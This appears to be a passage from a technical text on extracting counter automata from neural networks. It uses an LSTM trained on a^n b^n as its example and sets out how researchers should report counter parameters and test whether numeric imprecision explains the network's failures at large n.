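Which machine is best to extract depends on the aim. If the aim is to predict what the network will do, including its mistakes, the drifting counter is the best of the three. If the aim is to recover the rule that the network approximates, the ideal counter is better, even though it mispredicts the network on a^300 b^300. Weiss and colleagues take the second view when they write that the LSTM "has learned the essence of the counting based solution".

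Researchers describing the network itself should report the step sizes, the forget gate's value while counting, the threshold for acceptance, the number format and the lengths tested. They should measure the threshold separately, because the first failure determines only the ratio of the mismatch to the threshold. They should also predict at least one later error and report whether it occurred. If they report a bounded automaton instead, they should include the bound, as in "a^n b^n for n up to 256", because "a^n b^n" without a bound is not a claim about this network.

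For the rule, the report should state the ideal machine, the largest n up to which the network follows it, and the evidence that imprecision causes the failure beyond that point. Such evidence requires an intervention, such as subtracting a further 0.00195 of a step from this LSTM's counting cell at every b. If the network then accepts a^300 b^300 and rejects a^300 b^301, the rest of it already follows the rule, and uneven steps were the only obstacle. The correction has to be small and the same at every step, because freely chosen corrections could make almost any network fit almost any rule. A simpler check is to run the unedited network in 64-bit arithmetic. If it still fails at the same n, the fault is in the weights, not the number format.

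Abudy and colleagues distinguish an approximation that follows a rule with some noise from one that implements the wrong rule. In the 1993 stack networks, rounding the pushes and pops produced an automaton that performed better than the network itself, which suggests that the network's errors were noise. The Dyck-1 transformer accepted thousands of unbalanced strings, and it isn't obvious that rounding a counter's steps would fix this, so its two-rule grammar can be claimed to hold only for balanced input.
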